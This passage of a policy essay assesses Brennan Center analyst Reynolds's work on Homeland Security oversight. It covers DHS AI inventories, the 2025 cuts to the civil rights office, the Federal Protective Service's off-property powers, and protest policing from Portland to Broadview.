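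They argued that officials tend to defer to automated outputs, and that almost any AI used in immigration enforcement affects rights. The first point is a strong objection to treating human review as a safeguard. Acting on the second would bring many tools under oversight, including some minor ones, and might give a small oversight staff too much to review. A middle course would be to judge each tool by what happens to a person if it is wrong and the reviewing officer doesn't notice.

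Their criticism of CBP's disclosures is harder to answer. The inventory gave the same statement for every deployed CBP system that affected rights or safety and had no extension of the compliance deadline. The statement was that CBP had identified and mitigated the risks, but that information about them might be sensitive. It was given even for CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers, although DHS had published extensive details of the app's AI a few months earlier. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis did not have to list its AI, because separate national security rules apply to it.

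The inspector general reviewed the department's AI governance at about the same time. He praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and creating working groups, but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). DHS had an AI strategy but no formal plan for carrying it out, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The inspector general warned that without continuing governance, AI was more likely to "infringe upon the safety and rights of the American people", as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. This review was closer to the rights-focused auditing that Reynolds and Shahzad had asked for than was the work they criticized in 2023.

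The January 2025 article appears to be Reynolds's most recent on AI.

### The cuts of March 2025

Two months later, DHS dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office and of the two ombudsman offices that handled complaints about immigration detention and problems with immigration applications. The civil rights office went from 135 people to four full-time positions, according to Representative Mark Amodei, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on the department's budget. He said the office had grown to do far more than the law authorized. The department said the cuts would "streamline oversight" and that the three offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles", as reported in Roll Call's *Spending bill would solidify Trump cuts in DHS oversight* (2026).

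The department's complaint fits poorly with the 2023 report, which described a civil rights office that components could ignore with few consequences. If the office did obstruct enforcement, it had more influence than Reynolds and Shahzad described. But the department may have exaggerated the obstruction to justify the cuts.

Three outside groups sued, arguing that a 2007 law requires the civil rights office to investigate and review the department's policies periodically, and that nobody was doing this. In January 2026 they told the court that one employee was essentially running all three offices "with a skeleton crew". The case was still open then, and it is unclear whether the court has since ruled.

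Reynolds and Shahzad had addressed most of their recommendations to the secretary of homeland security. After the cuts, it was clear that this would achieve little under a secretary who wanted less oversight. They had also asked Congress to write the office's powers into law, but Congress had already given the office duties by statute, and DHS still removed nearly everyone who performed them. A law that set minimum staffing, or withheld money from the department's components until DHS restored the office, would be harder to get around.

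Scott Shuchart, who used to work for the civil rights office and ICE, doubted that even a fully staffed office would make much difference while top officials told agents they had immunity. This is a serious problem for Reynolds's approach, which relies heavily on advice and investigation inside the department. The proposed right to sue federal officials would depend less on the department's leaders, because people could take their cases to court themselves.

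### Congress and the 2026 proposals

A spending bill in January 2026 would have cut the civil rights office's funding from $43 million to $10 million, Roll Call reported. It would also have given the inspector general another $20 million to oversee immigration detention. A person familiar with the bill defended it as a compromise that would make the administration spend more on the three offices than it had been. Senate Democrats blocked the department's funding after federal immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis that month, according to Just Security's *Expert Survey on DHS, CBP, and ICE Reforms*.

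The Brennan Center's *Reforms to Curb DHS, ICE, CBP Overreach* (2026), published in February, called on Congress to restore the three offices in full. Most of its other oversight proposals, including the right to sue federal officers, repeat those in the 2023 report. O'Herron, Levinson-Waldman and James, not Reynolds, wrote the proposals, according to Davis Vanguard's *Experts Demand Congress Restore Oversight on Homeland Security* (2026).

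Congress passed an immigration funding bill in June without any of the reforms that lawmakers and activists had proposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Congress Approves Immigration Funding Despite Abuses* (2026).

### More AI and fewer overseers

The department's use of AI kept growing after the cuts. The inventory it published on January 28, 2026 listed 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Briefly's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, which described all 238 as deployed. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) described the inventory as also covering systems in development, so fewer may be in operation. The total had risen by almost 40 percent since July 2025. ICE added 24 uses, including tools to process tips, review social media and confirm identities with face recognition.

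The White House budget office told agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI by April 3, 2026, or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before deployment, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal. DHS has more than 50 high-impact uses but did not publish an update on their safeguards until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update generally filled in the missing information about managing risks, but DHS reclassified a few systems as not high-impact. CBP reclassified an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards.

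One inventory entry partly supports Reynolds and Levinson-Waldman's criticism. In the 2024 inventory, DHS decided that a real-time translation tool under development at ICE did not affect rights. The two objected that agents would probably use it to explain migrants' rights and deadlines. By 2026, what appears to be the same tool had a high-impact rating. It had been in use since June 2025, although the inventory published in January 2026 still described it as not yet deployed.

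The update also showed that ICE had retired the Hurricane Score. FedScoop reported no official explanation, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether seven years of scores were accurate.

Homeland Security's use of face recognition has become harder to track. The Brennan Center's February article described an app that agents were using to scan people on the street without consent, and noted that the department's 2023 face recognition policy had disappeared from its website. On July 24, 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three individuals sued over the department's collection of information about protesters and legal observers. They contend that DHS records observers with tools such as face recognition and license plate readers, then stores the information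 in its Automated Targeting System, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. CBP uses the same system to screen travelers. In 2025, Reynolds and Levinson-Waldman cited it as a system in which officers combine so many kinds of data that it is hard to tell how much any one AI output contributed to a decision.

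## The Federal Protective Service and the policing of protest

In late 2024 Reynolds turned to the Federal Protective Service, which guards about 9,000 federal buildings. The Brennan Center published *Inside the Federal Protective Service, Homeland Security’s Domestic Police Force* on October 8. On December 9 it published a shorter article, *The Little-Known Federal Agency That’s Primed to Crack Down on Dissent*, which had first run in Slate.

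Reynolds almost certainly wrote both the October brief and the December article. The article is by someone who was a DHS attorney in 2020 and who mentions having written the brief. Noah Chauvin also went from the department's legal office to the Brennan Center, but Reynolds spoke about limiting the agency's powers in The Intercept's *Trump’s Federal Cops Just Gave Themselves Expansive Anti-Protest Powers Targeting Masks* (November 2025).

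In the December article, Reynolds disclosed that he had advised the intelligence officers who operated in Portland in 2020 and had taken part in the internal reviews afterward. He and Patel had not mentioned this in their 2023 report. He therefore knows more about the operation than most of its critics, but he also has a personal stake in how it is explained. He blamed "politicized targeting and chaotic processes" and did not say what advice he gave.

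### How far officers may go from a federal building

The agency began as a small force of "special policemen" who enforced federal law on federal property. It took its present name in 1971 and moved to DHS under the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Intercept reported that it had roughly 900 officers. In August 2025, Brennan Center staff wrote in Just Security's *One Week of Trump's DC Takeover Attempt* that it had about 1,300 employees and 13,000 contract guards.

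The Federal Protective Service gets its powers from a short provision of federal law, section 1315 of title 40. Officers may work off federal property "to the extent necessary" to protect it and the people there. Congress did not define "necessary" or set a maximum distance. The homeland security secretary may also direct officers to carry out "other activities for the promotion of homeland security", and can lend the agency officers from CBP, ICE and other parts of the department, a practice called cross-designation. Those agencies employ about 90,000 officers, so the small police force can be greatly expanded at short notice.

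These provisions are most powerful in combination. A secretary who thinks it necessary to break up a crowd several blocks from a courthouse can send Border Patrol agents to do it, and section 1315 contains no guidance on how they should treat people exercising their right to protest.

The agency agrees that its powers are wide. In Senate testimony, Cline (2023) described its "broad law enforcement authorities". Reynolds acknowledged one restraint. The department's general counsel seems to have interpreted "other activities" to mean only those related to protecting federal property. But Reynolds did not think this interpretation was legally binding, and he pointed out that the intelligence office had stretched a similar catch-all in 2020 to cover protests against monuments.

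### Border agents in Portland

In the summer of 2020, some demonstrators in Portland, Oregon, broke windows and sprayed graffiti at a federal courthouse. The department deployed 755 officers to the city and used cross-designation to put border and immigration agents under the Federal Protective Service. About 300 of the officers were from the Border Patrol's special forces. Officers operated throughout the city, sometimes far from any federal building, and pulled protesters into unmarked vans, while the intelligence office compiled its dossiers. The DHS inspector general later found that many of the officers had not received enough training or preparation.

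Chad Wolf, then the acting secretary, said the vandals were not legitimate protesters. But the choice of officers troubled even former leaders within the department. Gil Kerlikowske, who led CBP under President Obama, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are federal forces trained to confront protesters in US cities?* that crowd control "isn't something that is in their wheelhouse".

Paul Rosenzweig, another former DHS official, thought the deployment was a misuse of the department's authority but probably legal. He called it "lawful but awful" in remarks republished in the R Street Institute's *Facing unrest on American streets, Trump turns Homeland Security powers inward*. If he was right, lawsuits alone will not prevent a similar deployment, and Reynolds has a good case for asking Congress to change the statute. Some of what officers did during the deployment is harder to defend as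 lawful. A court barred federal agents from targeting journalists for arrest, and in 2025 DHS paid to settle claims by Portland protesters, although a settlement does not establish that the claims were true.

### Monitoring protests elsewhere

Reynolds also cites the agency's surveillance of protests under presidents of both parties. In 2006 it issued a "civil activists and extremists action calendar" of 75 protests, 60 of which had nothing to do with federal property. In 2011 its officers tracked Occupy Wall Street protests in several states. A regional director asked for updates on the protesters "wherever they are in New England", while the department told the press that its involvement was rare and limited to federal property. In 2015 the agency sent 400 officers to monitor peaceful Black Lives Matter protests in Baltimore. In 2022 it issued regular intelligence reports on a convoy of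 truckers who opposed vaccine mandates, which one senior official appeared to justify by citing the risk of traffic delays for federal workers.

An agency that guards courthouses needs to know when a march will pass one. The 2006 calendar and the Occupy emails are persuasive because they show officers collecting information without that reason.

Reynolds overstated the case of a woman in Texas who had criticized the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. In the December article he wrote that the agency had "arrested and threatened to criminally charge" her. The October brief describes a visit to her house with Texas police and a warning letter, but no arrest. It also reproduces her post, which called for burning down every government building and added "Slaughter them all". Reynolds is probably right that this was hyperbole, but a force that protects government buildings could reasonably have looked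 into it. The letter is more troubling than the visit, because it warned of criminal charges and told her to avoid "harassing/threatening language" when contacting any government agency, without making clear which angry remarks would count.

Reynolds also argued that the broad mandate had probably distracted the agency from guarding buildings. The agency does manage its contract guards poorly, though they accounted for more than 76 percent of its budget in fiscal year 2024. GAO's recommendation that it improve the quality and consistency of data from its covert tests was still open in May 2026. But the brief cites an official who described similar failures in 2000, two years before the Homeland Security Act, so the guard problems are more likely to have other causes.

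### Proposals for Congress

In the October brief, Reynolds asked Congress to return the agency to working mainly at federal sites, end cross-designation and remove the secretary's power to assign "other activities". Under his proposals, officers would have to document specific facts before monitoring protected speech, and DHS would publish an annual report on its deployments, covering the legal justification, any work off federal property and any use of force.

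When an investigation led away from a federal building, the agency would generally refer it to the FBI, local police or another suitable force. This would work well for online threats and planned crimes, but less well during a riot, when 900 officers spread across the country might need reinforcements within hours. Reynolds wanted to leave officers some flexibility in emergencies but did not say who should reinforce them. In December he made the narrower request that Congress bar specialized police such as the Border Patrol from domestic law enforcement. This would address the worst feature of the federal response in Portland and leave more room for ordinary reinforcements.

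Both publications also warned about Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump administration. According to the Brennan Center brief, the plan would use the agency to "quash mass protests" and make it answer directly to political leaders. This is a critic's paraphrase, and the brief does not quote the plan. The second proposal matters more for Reynolds's argument because section 1315 leaves so much to the secretary's judgment.

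### Los Angeles and the evidence from video

In June 2025, protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, asked the military to support ICE, CBP and Federal Protective Service officers against "invasive, violent, insurrectionist mobs", Common Dreams reported. The department again cross-designated masked Border Patrol special forces to the Federal Protective Service, according to the August article by Brennan Center staff. DHS officers fired "less-lethal" weapons at journalists and activists and flew Predator drones over the city. Protesters and journalists sued.

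Human Rights Watch's *US Excessive Force Against LA Protesters* (2025) documented excessive force and "deliberate brutality" by local and state police and federal agents between June 6 and 14. Because so many forces were present, it is difficult to say how much of the violence the Federal Protective Service was responsible for.

That year Reynolds published an analysis in TIME of images and video from the protests. Other investigators have used the same kind of evidence. The Intercept (2025) reviewed footage of immigration raids in Los Angeles and interviewed detainees and witnesses. It found that agents had aimed guns at onlookers, launched tear gas into crowds and pressed people face down into the pavement. ProPublica and the documentary program FRONTLINE examined about 50 filmed incidents in which immigration officers used less-lethal weapons. In more than two dozen, officers appeared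 to break the government's own rules, for example by aiming at someone's head or spine.

Video is very good evidence that a particular act took place, and ProPublica's method is stronger than most because it measures each act against a written rule. But footage cannot show how often officers break the rules, since people are more likely to film and share violent encounters than calm ones. A clip may also omit what happened just before it starts. For Reynolds's purposes, footage is also limited because it may not show whether a Border Patrol agent is working for the Federal Protective Service or enforcing immigration law, which involve different legal powers. The annual reports he proposed, with the number of officers deployed under section 1315 and their legal justification, would supply much of this missing information.

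### The memorandum on off-property jurisdiction

In October 2025, Joseph Mazzara, the department's acting general counsel, wrote the memo on defending federal property that The Handbasket obtained. Another senior official, Benjamine Huffman, emailed it to the agency's staff. Some people had worried that section 1315 limited work off federal property, but Mazzara called their concerns "misplaced". He wrote that the only limits were "the edges of the constitution on one side and necessity on the other".

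He gave two examples. Officers on federal property can leave it to arrest someone who throws a rock at them from across the street, and they can enter a private home blocks away to end the threat from a sniper they have identified there. He concluded that nothing prevents officers from acting off federal property where "a reasonable nexus to protecting that property exists".

Few people would object to either example, but the conclusion Mazzara drew from them replaced Congress's word, "necessary", with an easier test, a reasonable connection to protecting the building. Stopping a sniper is plainly necessary to protect a building, but following a protest organizer home or watching a planning meeting across town has a reasonable connection to protecting it without being necessary. Huffman's covering email used a third phrase, "clear nexus", and extended the guidance to any DHS personnel who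 protect ICE or CBP facilities.

The memorandum is a better example of enabling lawyering than those Reynolds gave in 2023, because the department's top lawyer wrote it and it went to the officers who would rely on it. Reynolds's proposal to publish senior lawyers' memoranda would clearly have covered it.

When Federal Protective Service officers joined patrols in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, the Brennan Center staff writing in Just Security accepted that the agency had a large role in a city where the federal government owns about a quarter of the land. But they thought general patrolling fell outside its mandate under section 1315, even read generously.

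### The regulation of November 2025

In December 2024, Reynolds asked the outgoing Biden administration to release the agency's policies and guidance. On January 15, 2025, DHS proposed new rules for conduct on and around federal property. It described them as mostly housekeeping, and only one person submitted a comment. DHS published the final version in June. Violations can bring up to 30 days in prison or a $5,000 fine, according to ICNL, a nonprofit that tracks protest laws.

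The rules were due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the Trump administration moved the date up to November 5, 2025. Santana (2025), in *Trump administration speeds up new rules*, reported for the Associated Press that the rules let the agency charge people with a wider range of offenses on or off federal property. Previously, officers who saw misconduct off the property needed a specific federal crime to charge, or an agreement that let them enforce state or local law. DHS said the new offenses would "fill the void" where neither was available. The new offenses include blocking entrances, making loud noises that disrupt government employees, and wearing a disguise.

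The department justified the early date by citing a "cascade of violence" that it said threatened officers' lives and federal property every day. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said people had shot at officers, rammed them with vehicles and assaulted them. Capital & Main, which reported her statement, noted that videos had raised questions about at least some of the department's claims. The agency's daily reports, which The New York Times obtained, described protests in Portland on several days in late September as "low energy". Those reports do not rule out serious violence elsewhere, but they are hard to reconcile with the administration's account of Portland.

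Reynolds told The Intercept that DHS saw the regulation as "a go-ahead to operate well off federal property", potentially including private homes and businesses. His description fits the October memorandum better than the regulation, which mainly adds offenses that officers can charge. Athul Acharya, a Portland civil rights lawyer, pointed out in the same article that a regulation cannot give the agency more power than Congress has granted.

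Reynolds is also concerned about the ban on masks, which DHS said would apply only to people who hide their identity to avoid detection while breaking another law. That should protect someone who wears a frog costume as a joke, as some protesters did that fall. But loud noise can now be an offense too, so an officer could arrest a noisy protester in costume and cite both rules. Prosecutors might later drop the disguise charge, but the protest would be over by then. Reynolds warned that the rule would help agents "build a questionable narrative that these people are dangerous".

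A federal court has since held, in *Longworth v. Trump*, that a challenge to one provision of the regulation was likely to succeed. The plaintiffs protest at a federal building with ICE offices in Eugene, Oregon. The court thought the provision probably chilled speech because it was too vague, too broad or both, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS adopts regulation governing the protection of federal property*. This supports the worry about arbitrary charges, though a ruling on vagueness does not settle how far from a building officers may go.

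### Local police at Broadview

With little hope of action from Congress, Reynolds looked to cities and states. In November 2025, he and Matt Ruppert wrote *Defending ‘Sanctuary’ Principles During the Chicago Crackdown* for Just Security, during a federal immigration campaign that had reportedly led to almost 3,000 arrests. "Sanctuary" laws stop local police from helping with immigration enforcement. Reynolds and Ruppert pointed out that Chicago's laws, like many others, do not stop local officers from helping federal agents police protests against that enforcement.

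Local police had worked alongside federal agents for about a month outside an ICE detention center in Broadview, near Chicago, and had used barricades to mark off where people could protest. On November 1, state troopers and officers from several local forces helped federal agents overwhelm what Reynolds and Ruppert called a relatively small group of activists.

Reynolds and Ruppert based their legal argument on the Tenth Amendment, under which the federal government cannot order states to carry out its programs. That summer a federal judge in Illinois had relied on this principle to dismiss a federal lawsuit against the state's sanctuary policies. They reasoned that a state that may refuse to help with immigration arrests may also refuse to help with crowd control. The judge did not decide that question, but their reasoning seems sound because the principle applies regardless of the subject.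 They proposed that Illinois bar its police from countering protests near ICE facilities, withhold information about protesters from federal agencies, and remove federal officers from local offices where they have easy access to residents' data.

The practical case for keeping local police away is less certain. Federal agents may then face the crowd alone, and Reynolds's own work gives reasons to fear how Border Patrol officers would behave. Reynolds and Ruppert answered only that ICE already had thousands of federal agents available. This shows that ICE could defend its buildings, but not that protesters would be safer. Keeping local police away is also in some tension with the 2024 proposal to refer more off-site cases to them. A city could reconcile the two by investigating assaults and vandalism itself while refusing to clear streets or pass on protesters' names.

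Limits on sharing data are also easy to get around. Portland's council restricted cooperation with DHS in 2020, but Reynolds noted in the October brief that local police still share information through task forces, fusion centers and email lists, and that federal agencies can then pass it to DHS. He recommended that local laws also cover this onward sharing.

Reynolds's most recent public work appears to be the article with Ruppert and the interview with The Intercept, both from November 2025, so his present focus is uncertain. His Brennan Center colleagues have continued to work on protest surveillance. In February 2026, Levinson-Waldman and colleagues urged Congress to bar ICE and CBP from spending money on technology that collects information about people who protest or record federal agents.
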